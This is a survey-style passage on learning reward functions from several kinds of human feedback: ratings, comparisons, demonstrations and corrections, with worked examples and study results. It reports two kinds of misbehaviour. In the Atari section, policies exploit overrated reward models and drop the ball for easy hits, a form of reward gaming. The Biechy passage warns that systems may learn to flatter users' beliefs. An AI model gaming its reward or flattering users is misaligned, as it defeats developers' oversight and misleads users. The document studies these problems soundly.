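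A finer scale can recover some of the lost detail, at least from AI judges. Wang and colleagues asked AI judges for scores out of 100 and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This cut the conflict between ratings and comparisons from 23% to 15% for Llama-3.1-70B, and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o. They also used the finer scores to choose training data for DPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4o, rose from 20.9% to 24.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 15.1% to 18.8% for a Qwen model of similar size. It is less clear that people could use 100 levels consistently.

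People also use the same scale differently. Zhao and colleagues' experts gave average scores ranging from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Depending on the expert, between 10% and 81% of scores were a 1 or a 5. Some of this spread comes from the paintings, because different panels rated different categories, but every expert had first studied reference paintings for each score.

How much a harsh rater biases the scores depends on which answers they rate. If everyone rates everything, a harsh rater lowers all the averages equally. But if a harsh expert rates the medical answers and a lenient one rates the poems, with averages as far apart as 2.30 and 3.65, the poems gain 1.35 points just because of who rated them. A reward model trained on these scores will learn that poems are better. Comparisons within a prompt avoid this problem because the same person judges both answers, so any harshness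 cancels.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve AI judges scored essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest averaged 189 points below. People usually choose a judge by how well its scores correlate with human scores, but that correlation hardly differed between these judges. Subtracting each judge's average wouldn't be enough to correct the scores, because severity also varied with the quality of the essay.

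Ratings can still provide a common scale, which comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues ordered the paintings mainly by comparisons and set the scale using the few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. They estimated the scores with two methods, whose results differed by 0.28 points on average without using those paintings to set the scale and by 0.16 with them.

### Length, style and order in comparisons

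A preference for longer answers is the best-known bias in comparisons, but it isn't universal. In Bansal and colleagues' human data, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, though answers this short left little room for padding. Among the AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer answers was 11 percentage points stronger than people's, while that of two smaller models was slightly weaker.

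Changes in style can sway comparisons more than ratings. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight language models as judges of paired chatbot answers. Another language model rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and the researchers checked whether it now won. The verdict flipped in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two answers and 9% when they rated each answer separately.

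The rewriting may have improved some answers, so the researchers ran a second test with formatting rules that a program could check. When two answers both followed every rule, judges gave them the same rating in 85% to 93% of cases but called them a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Some of the equal ratings could reflect a ceiling effect, since both answers deserved full marks. A judge comparing two answers has to look for a difference, and the only one may be style.

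If people behave like these judges, ratings could help correct a reward model that has learned to reward confident prose. But people's ratings have their own biases. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated emotionally expressive text in several languages, and each extra emoji was associated with an average increase of 0.16 points. The increase was 0.33 points for one annotator and 0.09 for another, while the third showed no significant effect. One annotator's ranking of eight systems had a correlation of 0.95 with answer length, and another's had −0.26. If an annotator favors emojis, their ratings won't correct that bias in their comparisons.

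The order in which answers appear has a large effect on AI judges. Bansal and colleagues' prompt did not let GPT-3.5 declare a tie, but in 47% of pairs its choice changed when the two answers swapped places, and these pairs were counted as ties. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges of overall quality picked whichever answer came first in 16% of pairs and whichever came second in 5%.

For a reward model, though, order effects are much less dangerous than length effects. Suppose one answer is better by 1, β is 1, and the annotator unconsciously adds 1 to the score of whichever answer comes first. The better answer wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. With random order, it wins 69% of the time instead of the 73% it would win without the bias, so the reward model learns a gap of 0.8, which is too small but has the right sign.

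Suppose the annotator adds 1 to the longer answer instead, and the worse answer is longer. Each answer then wins half the time in either order, and the reward model learns that they are equally good. Because the reward model can detect length, it can also repeat the mistake on new answers. Randomizing the order turns an order effect into something like noise, but it doesn't do this to a bias towards a property of the answer itself. Reward models can also have their own position biases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found them when the answer options appeared as a list within the text, with deviations of 2% to 28% between positions.

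### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People who compare clips may judge each one by its *regret*, here meaning its shortfall from the best possible behaviour, and not by its return. In a task without randomness or discounting,

regret(clip) = V*(start) − [return of the clip + V*(end)]

where V*(s) is the highest return available from state s onwards.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example with two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car starts safe and ends about to hit a wall. In the second, it starts out heading for the wall and escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash is worth −50, a scrape −5 and everything else 0. The first clip has a return of 0, but its regret is 0 − (0 − 50) = 50. The second has a return of −5, which was the best available, so its regret is −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0. The standard model predicts that people will prefer the first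 clip, which ends just before the crash, because its return is higher.

To see which model fits real people better, the researchers taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move normally cost a dollar or two. They analysed 1,812 comparisons of short clips by 50 people. The regret model predicted the choices better than the return model, with an average cross-entropy of 0.57 against 0.62, where guessing would score 0.69.

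The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. With about 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the return model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one. The return model had an advantage in these tests, because the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help it. Without those comparisons, its policies did worse than moving at random.

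Part of the reason is that if comparisons of equally long clips are treated as judgements of return, they can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. If that constant turns a penalty of 1 per step into a reward of 1, the van gets more total reward by never arriving. Treating the comparisons as judgements of regret avoids this ambiguity, because a change in the best route also changes which clips fall short of it.

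*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by return. The learner treats each action's shortfall from the best available action as its reward. In the earlier chair example, lining up the leg and attaching it are each the best available move, so they get 0. Forcing the leg in earns 5 when 9 was available, so it gets −4. This is potential shaping with V* as the potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

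The misreading matters more when a second type of feedback reflects actual return. Someone who rates the two good moves by what they earn will give attaching the leg 10 and lining it up 0, while someone who compares them by regret will find them equally good. Neither person has made a mistake, but a learner that models both as reporting return has to treat the conflict as error. It may then give less weight to whichever type fits its current reward estimate less well.

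### What a demonstrator could have done

A demonstration is evidence of what a person prefers only relative to the alternatives they had, so systematic errors often come from assuming the wrong set of alternatives. Limited skill is an obvious cause. In Ghosal and colleagues' study, participants compared routes almost perfectly but made real mistakes when they had to steer a sliding marker.

Suppose a teacher is guiding the robot arm past a colleague. There is a slow, wide path, a fast, wide path that the teacher can't manage by hand, and a fast path that passes too close. If the teacher cares about speed as well as safety, the paths' returns are 1, 2 and 0, in that order. If the teacher likes slow movement, they are 2, 1 and 0. In both cases, the teacher demonstrates the slow, wide path because it is the best one they can produce.

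With β = 1, a robot that treats all three paths as possible calculates that this demonstration is 2.7 times as probable if the teacher likes slow movement. For a robot that accounts for the teacher's limits, it is only 1.2 times as probable. More demonstrations compound the first robot's error. After ten, its odds in favour of slow movement are about 22,000 to 1, compared with 6 to 1 for the second robot. Asking the teacher to compare the two wide paths avoids the problem, because the teacher doesn't have to produce either. Each choice of the fast path cancels one demonstration.

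Freedman and colleagues measured which errors in the choice set do the most harm. In a grid with lava, a simulated person picked the best route from one set of options, while the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of error and compared the resulting policy with the one the robot would have learned from the correct set. Negative regret in the table means the error happened to help.

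| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Includes extra options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Includes extra options | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

When the best option was available to the person, errors in the choice set did almost no harm on average. The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because swapping the two sets exactly reverses the effect. Freedman and colleagues prove that such effects cancel if the person would choose the same option from either set and each set is equally likely to be the robot's. An individual error can still do harm. Leaving out real options also tended to make the robot overconfident, while including extra ones made it too cautious.

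The worst case combines both errors with a missing best option. For example, a person might have only two bad routes available and pick the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set leaves out the other bad route but includes several shorter routes with less lava, the person seems to have chosen the worst route, and the robot infers that they like lava and long journeys. When the set contains all the person's real options, at least one is usually worse than the chosen route, so the robot can't be so completely wrong.

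Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming a choice set that is too large rather than too small. The direction of this advice is more reliable than the size of the effect, because the median regret was zero for every kind of error and a few cases with very high regret produced the average of 2.06, which has a standard error of about 1.3. Assuming a large set can also lead to regret when the person overlooks the best option. In a separate test, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although stopping elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the person had rejected the lava-free route, and its regret was 0.67.

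### What a correction leaves alone and what it changes by accident

People who correct a system's output may anchor on it and consider only small changes. Suppose a chatbot writes 400 words about the South African president when 100 would do, and an editor replaces "Jacob Zuma" with "Cyril Ramaphosa" but leaves the rest. A learning algorithm that models the editor as choosing from all possible answers will treat the length as deliberate. One that models the choice as between the draft and the edited version will get no information about length, because both have about 400 words.

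The two-option likelihood is therefore safer with editors who anchor, though less informative. Ratings of the edited answers could help, because a low score would indicate that something is still wrong, even if it wouldn't identify the length as the problem.

Unintended changes can mislead even the two-option version. A teacher who pushes the arm to straighten the chair leg might also move it 10 cm closer to a colleague. The correction indicates only that the new path is better, so the learner credits both the straighter leg and the smaller distance. These accidents cancel out over many corrections if teachers push the arm closer about as often as they push it away, but if they always stand on the same side and pull, the robot learns to crowd people. Asking people to compare two paths with equally straight legs but different distances would reveal the mistake.

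## When a second source helps and when it misleads

A comparison can expose a mistake in a correction because errors in the two have different causes. The general argument for mixing feedback types depends on three premises: the types measure the same reward, their errors differ, and the learner weights each type correctly.

Extra feedback can do harm even though it only narrows the set of candidate rewards. In the framework of *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, feedback rules candidates out completely, so one wrong piece removes the true reward from the set, and later correct feedback cannot restore it. A single error does less harm when feedback is modeled with likelihoods, which make a reward improbable instead of impossible, but enough biased feedback can still effectively rule out the true reward.

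### Bias, variance and the amount of data

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better one answer is than another. A few careful ratings give an unbiased estimate with a variance of 1. Comparisons give an estimate with a variance of 0.1, but the annotators favor long answers, which biases it by 0.5. An estimate's mean squared error is its variance plus its squared bias, so it is 1 for the ratings and 0.1 + 0.5² = 0.35 for the comparisons.

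A standard way to combine two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The comparisons then get a weight of 10/11 and the ratings 1/11:

variance = (10/11)² × 0.1 + (1/11)² × 1 ≈ 0.091

bias = (10/11) × 0.5 ≈ 0.455

mean squared error ≈ 0.091 + 0.455² ≈ 0.30

The biased comparisons have cut the error by 70%. With more data of both types, the variances shrink and the bias stays the same.

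| Amount of data | Ratings alone | Comparisons alone | Inverse-variance average | Best weights, if the size of the bias is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 4.4 times | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 100 times | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.0096 |

With 100 times the data of both kinds, adding the comparisons makes the error about 20 times larger. The average beats the ratings alone only while the squared bias is smaller than the sum of the two variances. With n times the data, this requires 0.25 < 1.1/n, or n < 4.4. A biased source can therefore help when unbiased data is scarce and do harm when it is plentiful, unless the learner models the bias. If the developer collects 100 times as many comparisons but no more ratings, the average has an error of about 0.25, still much lower than the error of 1 from the ratings alone.

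Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, study the same problem in medicine, where a small randomised trial is unbiased and a large set of observational data may not be. For independent estimates, the best weight on the biased source is

σᵤ² / (μ² + σᵤ² + σ_b²)

where σᵤ² and σ_b² are the variances of the unbiased and biased estimates, and μ is the bias. Inverse-variance weighting is the special case in which μ is zero. The last column of the table uses the full formula, and its error never exceeds that of the ratings alone.

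The developer has to estimate μ from the disagreement between the two sources, and this disagreement is noisier than the unbiased estimate. At the crossover, the bias equals one standard error of the disagreement. A conventional significance test would detect a bias that small about 17% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 35 times the original data, so over a wide range the comparisons do harm and the developer probably can't tell.

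Oberst and colleagues found a similar range in simulations of several methods that estimate the bias and adjust the weights. Most of these methods did worst when the bias was large enough to matter but still hard to detect. For a single quantity, no method can beat using the unbiased source alone at every level of bias. With three or more quantities, some methods always reduce the total squared error, but they can still make the estimate of any one quantity worse. Reducing the total error therefore does little to protect a reward model, because a policy can exploit a single overrated feature.

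Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, extend the trade-off to training a policy. In each of K rounds, M sources, such as annotators and AI judges, compare the policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Each source's choice probabilities can differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most ω over all rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the best regret that an algorithm can guarantee is

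√(K/M) + ω

More sources shrink the first term but not the second. With 10,000 rounds and four sources, the first term is 50, so further sources help little once ω is well above 50. An ω of 50 corresponds to an average error of half a percentage point per comparison. Shi and colleagues also construct a case in which a learner that treats all labels as unbiased has a regret of about ω√K. With ω = 10, this is 1,000, whereas a learner that allows for the bias could keep its regret to about 60.

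### Whether a learner can model the bias

If the developer knew that length added 0.5 to the comparisons, they could subtract it and get an error of 0.09 with the original data. Learning such a correction from behaviour is much harder. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that attributes the delay to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night.

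More data doesn't settle which reward a person has, because any behaviour is compatible with any reward. This impossibility result comes from *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). As Shah and colleagues explain, the person might follow a decision procedure that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour. Even flawless demonstrations fit someone who wants the opposite and always picks the option that is worst by their own reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such explanations.

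Shah and colleagues therefore added assumptions. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small grid worlds, including impatient and overconfident ones, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. One version of the method first learned from tasks with known rewards. Another started from the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal.

| Method | Share of the possible reward, averaged over demonstrators | Actions predicted correctly, for the optimal demonstrator |
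|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67% | 61% |
| Assume Boltzmann choice | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the bias from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn the bias and reward together, starting near optimal | 86% | 64% |
| Learn the bias and reward together, from scratch | 3% | 72% |

The last method predicted behaviour best but recovered almost none of the reward, so good prediction of one feedback type is weak evidence that the learned reward is right. However, the neural network behind the gains in the middle rows planned imprecisely. For an optimal demonstrator, the network that learned from known rewards recovered 87% of the reward, while an exact planner recovered 98%. When feedback types are mixed, a learner could perhaps use trusted comparisons in place of known rewards to work out how a person's demonstrations go wrong.

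Some biases can't be detected from a person's choices. Suppose a user notices only 80% of an assistant's successes and mistakes 10% of its failures for successes. An assistant that succeeds 70% of the time then seems to succeed 59% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose assistant succeeds 59% of the time. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of observing their choices can distinguish the two users.

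Biechy and colleagues also prove that an observer can detect confirmation bias, the habit of discounting evidence against one's beliefs, by making a user's favourite option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a strongly biased one carries on. The observer must control what users experience, and deliberately giving people bad results has obvious drawbacks. Asking users what they saw might be gentler, but Biechy and colleagues leave such reports out because a system that relies on them may learn to flatter the user's beliefs.

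A small error in the model of the person can also matter a lot. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which mistakes a learner can make about a demonstrator and still rank all policies correctly, given unlimited data. Under the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is harmless when the learner uses demonstrations alone, but this result doesn't cover a mixture in which β also sets the weights. A wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about what actions lead to can make the ranking wrong under every standard model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even a tiny mistake of either kind can allow a very large error in the reward.

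In the chair example, suppose lining the leg up earns 890, attaching it next earns −990, and forcing it in without lining it up earns 5. With a discount factor of 0.89, lining up first returns 890 − 0.89 × 990 = 8.9, exactly as under the original reward. A learner that assumes 0.89 therefore can't use demonstrations to reject this strange reward. But if the true factor is 0.9, lining up first returns −1, and forcing the leg in looks better.

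A learner has no particular reason to pick such an extreme reward, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards may remove some of these cases. But they object to the more optimistic bound proved by Hong and colleagues because it measures squared error in the reward's parameters, and two rewards can be very close by that measure yet rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other data. The chair example supports this suggestion, since one comparison of short clips would rule out the strange reward, just as it ruled out the shaped one.

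### When both types share an error

The clip comparison works because it doesn't depend on the discount factor that misled the learner. If one annotator likes long answers, by contrast, that preference will probably show in their ratings, comparisons and edits. When two estimates have the same bias of 0.5, every weighted average of them has it too. The difference between the estimates, which Oberst and colleagues use to estimate bias, is also zero on average.

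When different types of feedback agree because they share a bias, the learner becomes overconfident. Suppose 30% of annotators judge purely by length, and the rest are right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Before any feedback, each of two answers is equally likely to be the better one. One annotator then rates the longer answer higher, prefers it in a comparison, and lengthens the shorter one when editing.

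The first judgement has a probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.93 if the longer answer is better and 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37 if it is worse. This raises the probability that the longer answer is better from 50% to 72%. A learner that treats the three judgements as independent multiplies this ratio three times and reaches 94%. The correct calculation allows for the chance that all three come from someone who judges by length:

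(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9³) / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1³) ≈ 2.7

The correct probability is therefore 73%, so the second and third judgements added almost no information. If the three judgements had come from three annotators picked at random, the correct probability would have been 94%. A developer who can collect three judgements may learn more by getting them from different people than by getting three types from one person.

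Collecting feedback from different people doesn't help if nearly all of them share the bias. Shi and colleagues prove a guarantee that assumes sources err independently for a fixed pair of behaviours, but even then, adding sources doesn't change ω. The second type of feedback needs to have a different cause of error. A fact-checker's verdict, for example, has little to do with length.

### When the types express different goals

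The discussion so far has assumed one true reward and some faulty evidence about it. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and give in to temptation. Or both wishes may be sincere, in which case no single reward fits both what she says and what she does.

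In a second example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. Her words suggest a reward of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, while her bookings suggest −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. Averaging the two gives −5 per dollar and −5 per hour.

| Flight | Reward from her words | Reward from her bookings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | −18 | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | −35 |
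| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | −18 | −82 | −50 |

Averaging the two sources favours the $2 flight, which neither ranks first. That might be a sensible compromise, or Alice might have a meeting this time and need the fastest flight. If a learner assumes equal Gaussian noise in both sources, adding the second halves its uncertainty, whether the two agree or contradict each other.

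Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a learner should become less certain when its sources conflict, so that it asks Alice before booking. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates behaviour under each reward and looks for rewards that would explain mixtures of the two behaviours. Acting on any of these rewards does at least as well, by the true reward, as acting on the worse of the two originals. This guarantee is modest, and they tested the method only in a toy cooking world. Considering more rewards possible can also make a system so cautious that it does very little.

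What people do can conflict with what they prefer. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, found that people prefer a car that drives significantly more defensively than they do, in a style they mistakenly think is their own. A learner that combined their driving with their comparisons of rides would average the style they prefer with their actual style, which they don't want from the car.

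What people say they want can also differ from what they choose because they have trouble putting their preferences into words. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI system better through example choices than through written instructions, apparently for this reason. Many didn't realise which method worked better for them. Economists who combine surveys with real purchases face the same ambiguity, and *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) notes that they have usually had to restrict how far the two can differ.

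### Tests that separate the cases

A developer can check some of this before training. They can ask the same person the same question again after a delay. They can also train a reward model on one feedback type and measure how well it predicts held-out feedback of another type from the same people.

| Cause of error or conflict | Same person, same question again | Predicting one type from the other |
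|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Answers often change | Poor, with no pattern in the errors |
| Bias in one type | Answers mostly repeat | Poor, with errors that follow a feature such as length |
| The same bias in both types | Answers mostly repeat | Good |
| Different goals | Answers mostly repeat | Poor, with errors that follow a feature |

Agreement between repeated answers, such as the 68% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, also gives the prediction test a baseline. If each answer matches a stable preference with probability p, and errors are independent, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. Equally reliable ratings that express the same preference should also agree with the comparisons about 68% of the time. Random error alone would account for the disagreement at that level, but agreement of only 55% would point to a bias or a second goal.

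Inconsistent answers can skew the data rather than average out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that one annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 at different times, presumably because there was nothing in it to have a preference about. Among people who rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave scores 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Part of this gap may arise because someone who gives nearly everything a high score has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but nobody has yet tested whether removing them improves a reward model.

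Stable answers can also be wrong. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again much later in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. But annotators agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each seems to have applied their own standard consistently. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would also pass a repetition test.

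Neither test detects a bias that both types share, so developers need evidence from outside the labels. They can use questions with known answers, or edit pairs so that the answers differ only in length and see whether the verdict changes. A bias in one type produces the same pattern in the table as a conflict of goals, and better statistics won't separate the two. The most direct way to tell them apart is to show people where their answers conflict. A driver who watches a recording of their own driving might decide that they want a calmer car, or that they had misjudged how they drive. Some people will stand by both answers, and the developer then has to decide which one the policy should follow.

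## Demonstrations combined with comparisons and corrections

Researchers combine demonstrations with comparisons more often than any other pair of feedback types, because each makes up for a practical weakness in the other. A robot arm that starts by moving at random may never bring a chair leg near the chair, so a person comparing two such runs has little reason to prefer either. One demonstration, in which a person guides the arm, shows it where to go. But a policy that only imitates people can't do much better than they do, and steering a robot arm is difficult. Comparisons help because people can often recognise a better run than they can produce.

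Demonstrations can serve as evidence about the reward, or they can train the policy while comparisons train the reward model. Demonstrations that train only the policy can't directly correct errors in the reward model, but they change which behaviour people compare.

### Demonstrations as a starting belief

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced a method called DemPref that uses demonstrations as evidence about the reward. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* later improved the way it chooses questions. The reward is a weighted sum of features that a designer supplies, such as a gripper's distance from its goal and its height above the table:

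R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

Here Φ(ξ) lists the feature totals along trajectory ξ, and w lists the weights to learn. The method works as follows:

1. The person gives one or more demonstrations.
2. The learner gives each candidate w a starting probability proportional to exp(β_D w · Φ_D), where Φ_D adds up the features of all the demonstrations.
3. The learner shows the person two new trajectories, and the person picks the better one.
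4. The learner updates the probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model and returns to step 3. In the later version, it stops when even the best question would cost more than its information is worth.

Step 2 leaves out the Boltzmann likelihood's sum over all possible trajectories, although this sum depends on w. If every path the arm could take spent the same time above the table, that feature would cancel in the full likelihood, which would then give no information about how much the person cares about the table. Without the sum, step 2 treats the time above the table as the person's choice and raises its weight. A low β_D, such as the 0.02 in most of the later simulations, limits this error.

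For step 3, Palan and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would each rule out as many candidate weights as possible. This rule has an odd flaw, which is that showing the same trajectory twice gets the highest possible score. Each answer then has a probability of one half under every w, so the rule treats the question as maximally uncertain. The later version uses expected information gain, which can be written as

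gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and E averages over the candidate weights. The gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's uncertainty when answering. For two identical trajectories, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If the person would be certain to choose A under half the candidate weights and certain to choose B under the other half, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. People in the user studies found questions chosen this way significantly easier to answer.

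Palan and colleagues found that one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons in simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and moving a robot arm. After one demonstration and ten comparisons, the learned reward weights were as accurate as after 30 comparisons alone in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the arm task.

Three demonstrations worked worse than one for the robot arm, but better than none. The researchers explain that the arm is harder to demonstrate well, so extra demonstrations made the learner more confident in the wrong weights. Keeping the demonstration as a third option in each question helped, particularly when the demonstration was poor. The person ranked all three options, and the winner carried over to the next question. In the landing task, ten of these questions after a poor demonstration worked as well as about 20 ordinary ones.

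In a user study, 15 people taught a physical robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers chose these amounts because the two methods worked about equally well when a simulated person gave the feedback. Participants thought the robot trained with both kinds of feedback did the task better and preferred to use it again (p = 0.02 for both).

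Many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard. A learner given only their demonstrations often put too much weight on avoiding the block. In a new layout with the block closer, the robot sometimes didn't try to reach the goal. Participants didn't find the mixture significantly easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

### Whether to ask for demonstrations first

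The theorem in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that favours collecting demonstrations before choosing comparison questions rests on splitting the total information about w into two parts:

I(w; D, answers) = I(w; D) + I(w; answers | D)

Here I(w; D) is the information that the demonstrations D give about w, which does not depend on when the demonstrations arrive. The answers can add more information if the learner sees D before choosing its questions, because it can then avoid asking about what is already clear from D.

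The theorem assumes that demonstrations follow the Boltzmann model and that the person would give the same ones before or after the comparison questions. The second assumption may fail if a teacher watches the robot's attempts first and then demonstrates the part it gets wrong. The proof also has a gap. The inequality holds for one question, but for several it requires the learner to find the best series. DemPref picks questions one at a time, which doesn't guarantee that.

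In simulations, using a demonstration before comparisons was consistently but only slightly better than using it after them. Leaving out the demonstration did much more harm, especially when there were few comparisons. The researchers gave the learner one error-free demonstration and 15 comparisons in four tasks, with 100 random rewards in each.

The theorem doesn't justify collecting demonstrations from unreliable people, because Ghosal and colleagues found such people's comparisons more informative. It also measures information under the learner's own model, so a learner that overrates a clumsy demonstration will become confident in the wrong weights and then choose questions to distinguish between them. It therefore makes sense to use existing demonstrations first, but to set β cautiously.

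### Demonstrations and comparisons in nine Atari games

DemPref needs a designer to supply the features. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) instead used neural networks that learned from the screen. They first trained a policy to imitate an expert game tester. During reinforcement learning they kept the tester's games in the training data, with an extra loss term that favoured the tester's actions. Meanwhile, a reward model learned from comparisons of 1.7-second clips of the policy's play.

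In some runs, the researchers also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. They paired each clip from the early policy with a random demonstration clip and automatically labelled the demonstration clip as better. This turned 500 initial comparisons into 1,500 without more human work. In most runs, a simulated judge compared clips by their game score, giving between 1,133 and 6,800 comparisons.

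Adding comparisons to demonstrations beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, and about 1,000 comparisons were enough in seven of the nine games. Adding demonstrations to comparisons had a less consistent effect. The table shows average scores for six games. Both trained policies used 6,800 comparisons.

| Game | Human demonstrator | Comparisons only | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels |
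|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |

The other three games, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, require a lot of exploration before a player scores. Comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, where most pairs of clips contain no points and end in a tie. With demonstrations and automatic labels, the policy scored 3,000 in Montezuma's Revenge and 52,000 in Private Eye. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement.

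Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game that the tester played relatively poorly. When the researchers gradually removed the loss term that favoured the tester's actions, the Enduro score rose, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell. No single schedule for weighting the demonstrations worked well for all the games.

The automatic labels had a similar weakness. They helped in the three exploration games and made no significant difference in most others. In Breakout they lowered the score because the tester never used the strongest tactic, tunneling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it. A label is wrong whenever the policy plays better than the demonstrator, which becomes more likely as the policy improves. Limiting the labels to clips from the early policy reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

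Policies beat the tester's average only in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, where the tester did badly. The reward model didn't always cause the low scores in other games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the same learning algorithm reached only 4,640 when it trained on the real game score. In Seaquest, however, it reached 12,400 with the real score and 500 with the learned reward, partly because comparisons didn't convey how much more rescuing divers was worth than shooting enemies.

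When contractors replaced the simulated judge, results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Breakout and Pong, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes get more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game score doesn't, and the policy became passive. These runs used no automatic labels, so the demonstrations trained only the policy and gave the reward model no direct evidence against the contractors' bias.

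Ibarz and colleagues also froze reward models from successful runs and used them to train new policies from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training the reward model and policy together in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, because the policy had found behaviour that the reward model overrated. During joint training, judges see such behaviour and mark it down. A reward model that guided one policy well can therefore fail with another, even after training on thousands of comparisons and on demonstrations.

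### Using demonstrations to limit the choice of policies

Keeping a policy close to the demonstrations is one way to stop it from behaving in ways that nobody has judged. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) analyses a strict version of this idea. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions (behavioural cloning). It then uses comparisons to find the best policy among those whose trajectories resemble the cloned policy's. The drift penalty in chatbot training is a looser version of this constraint.

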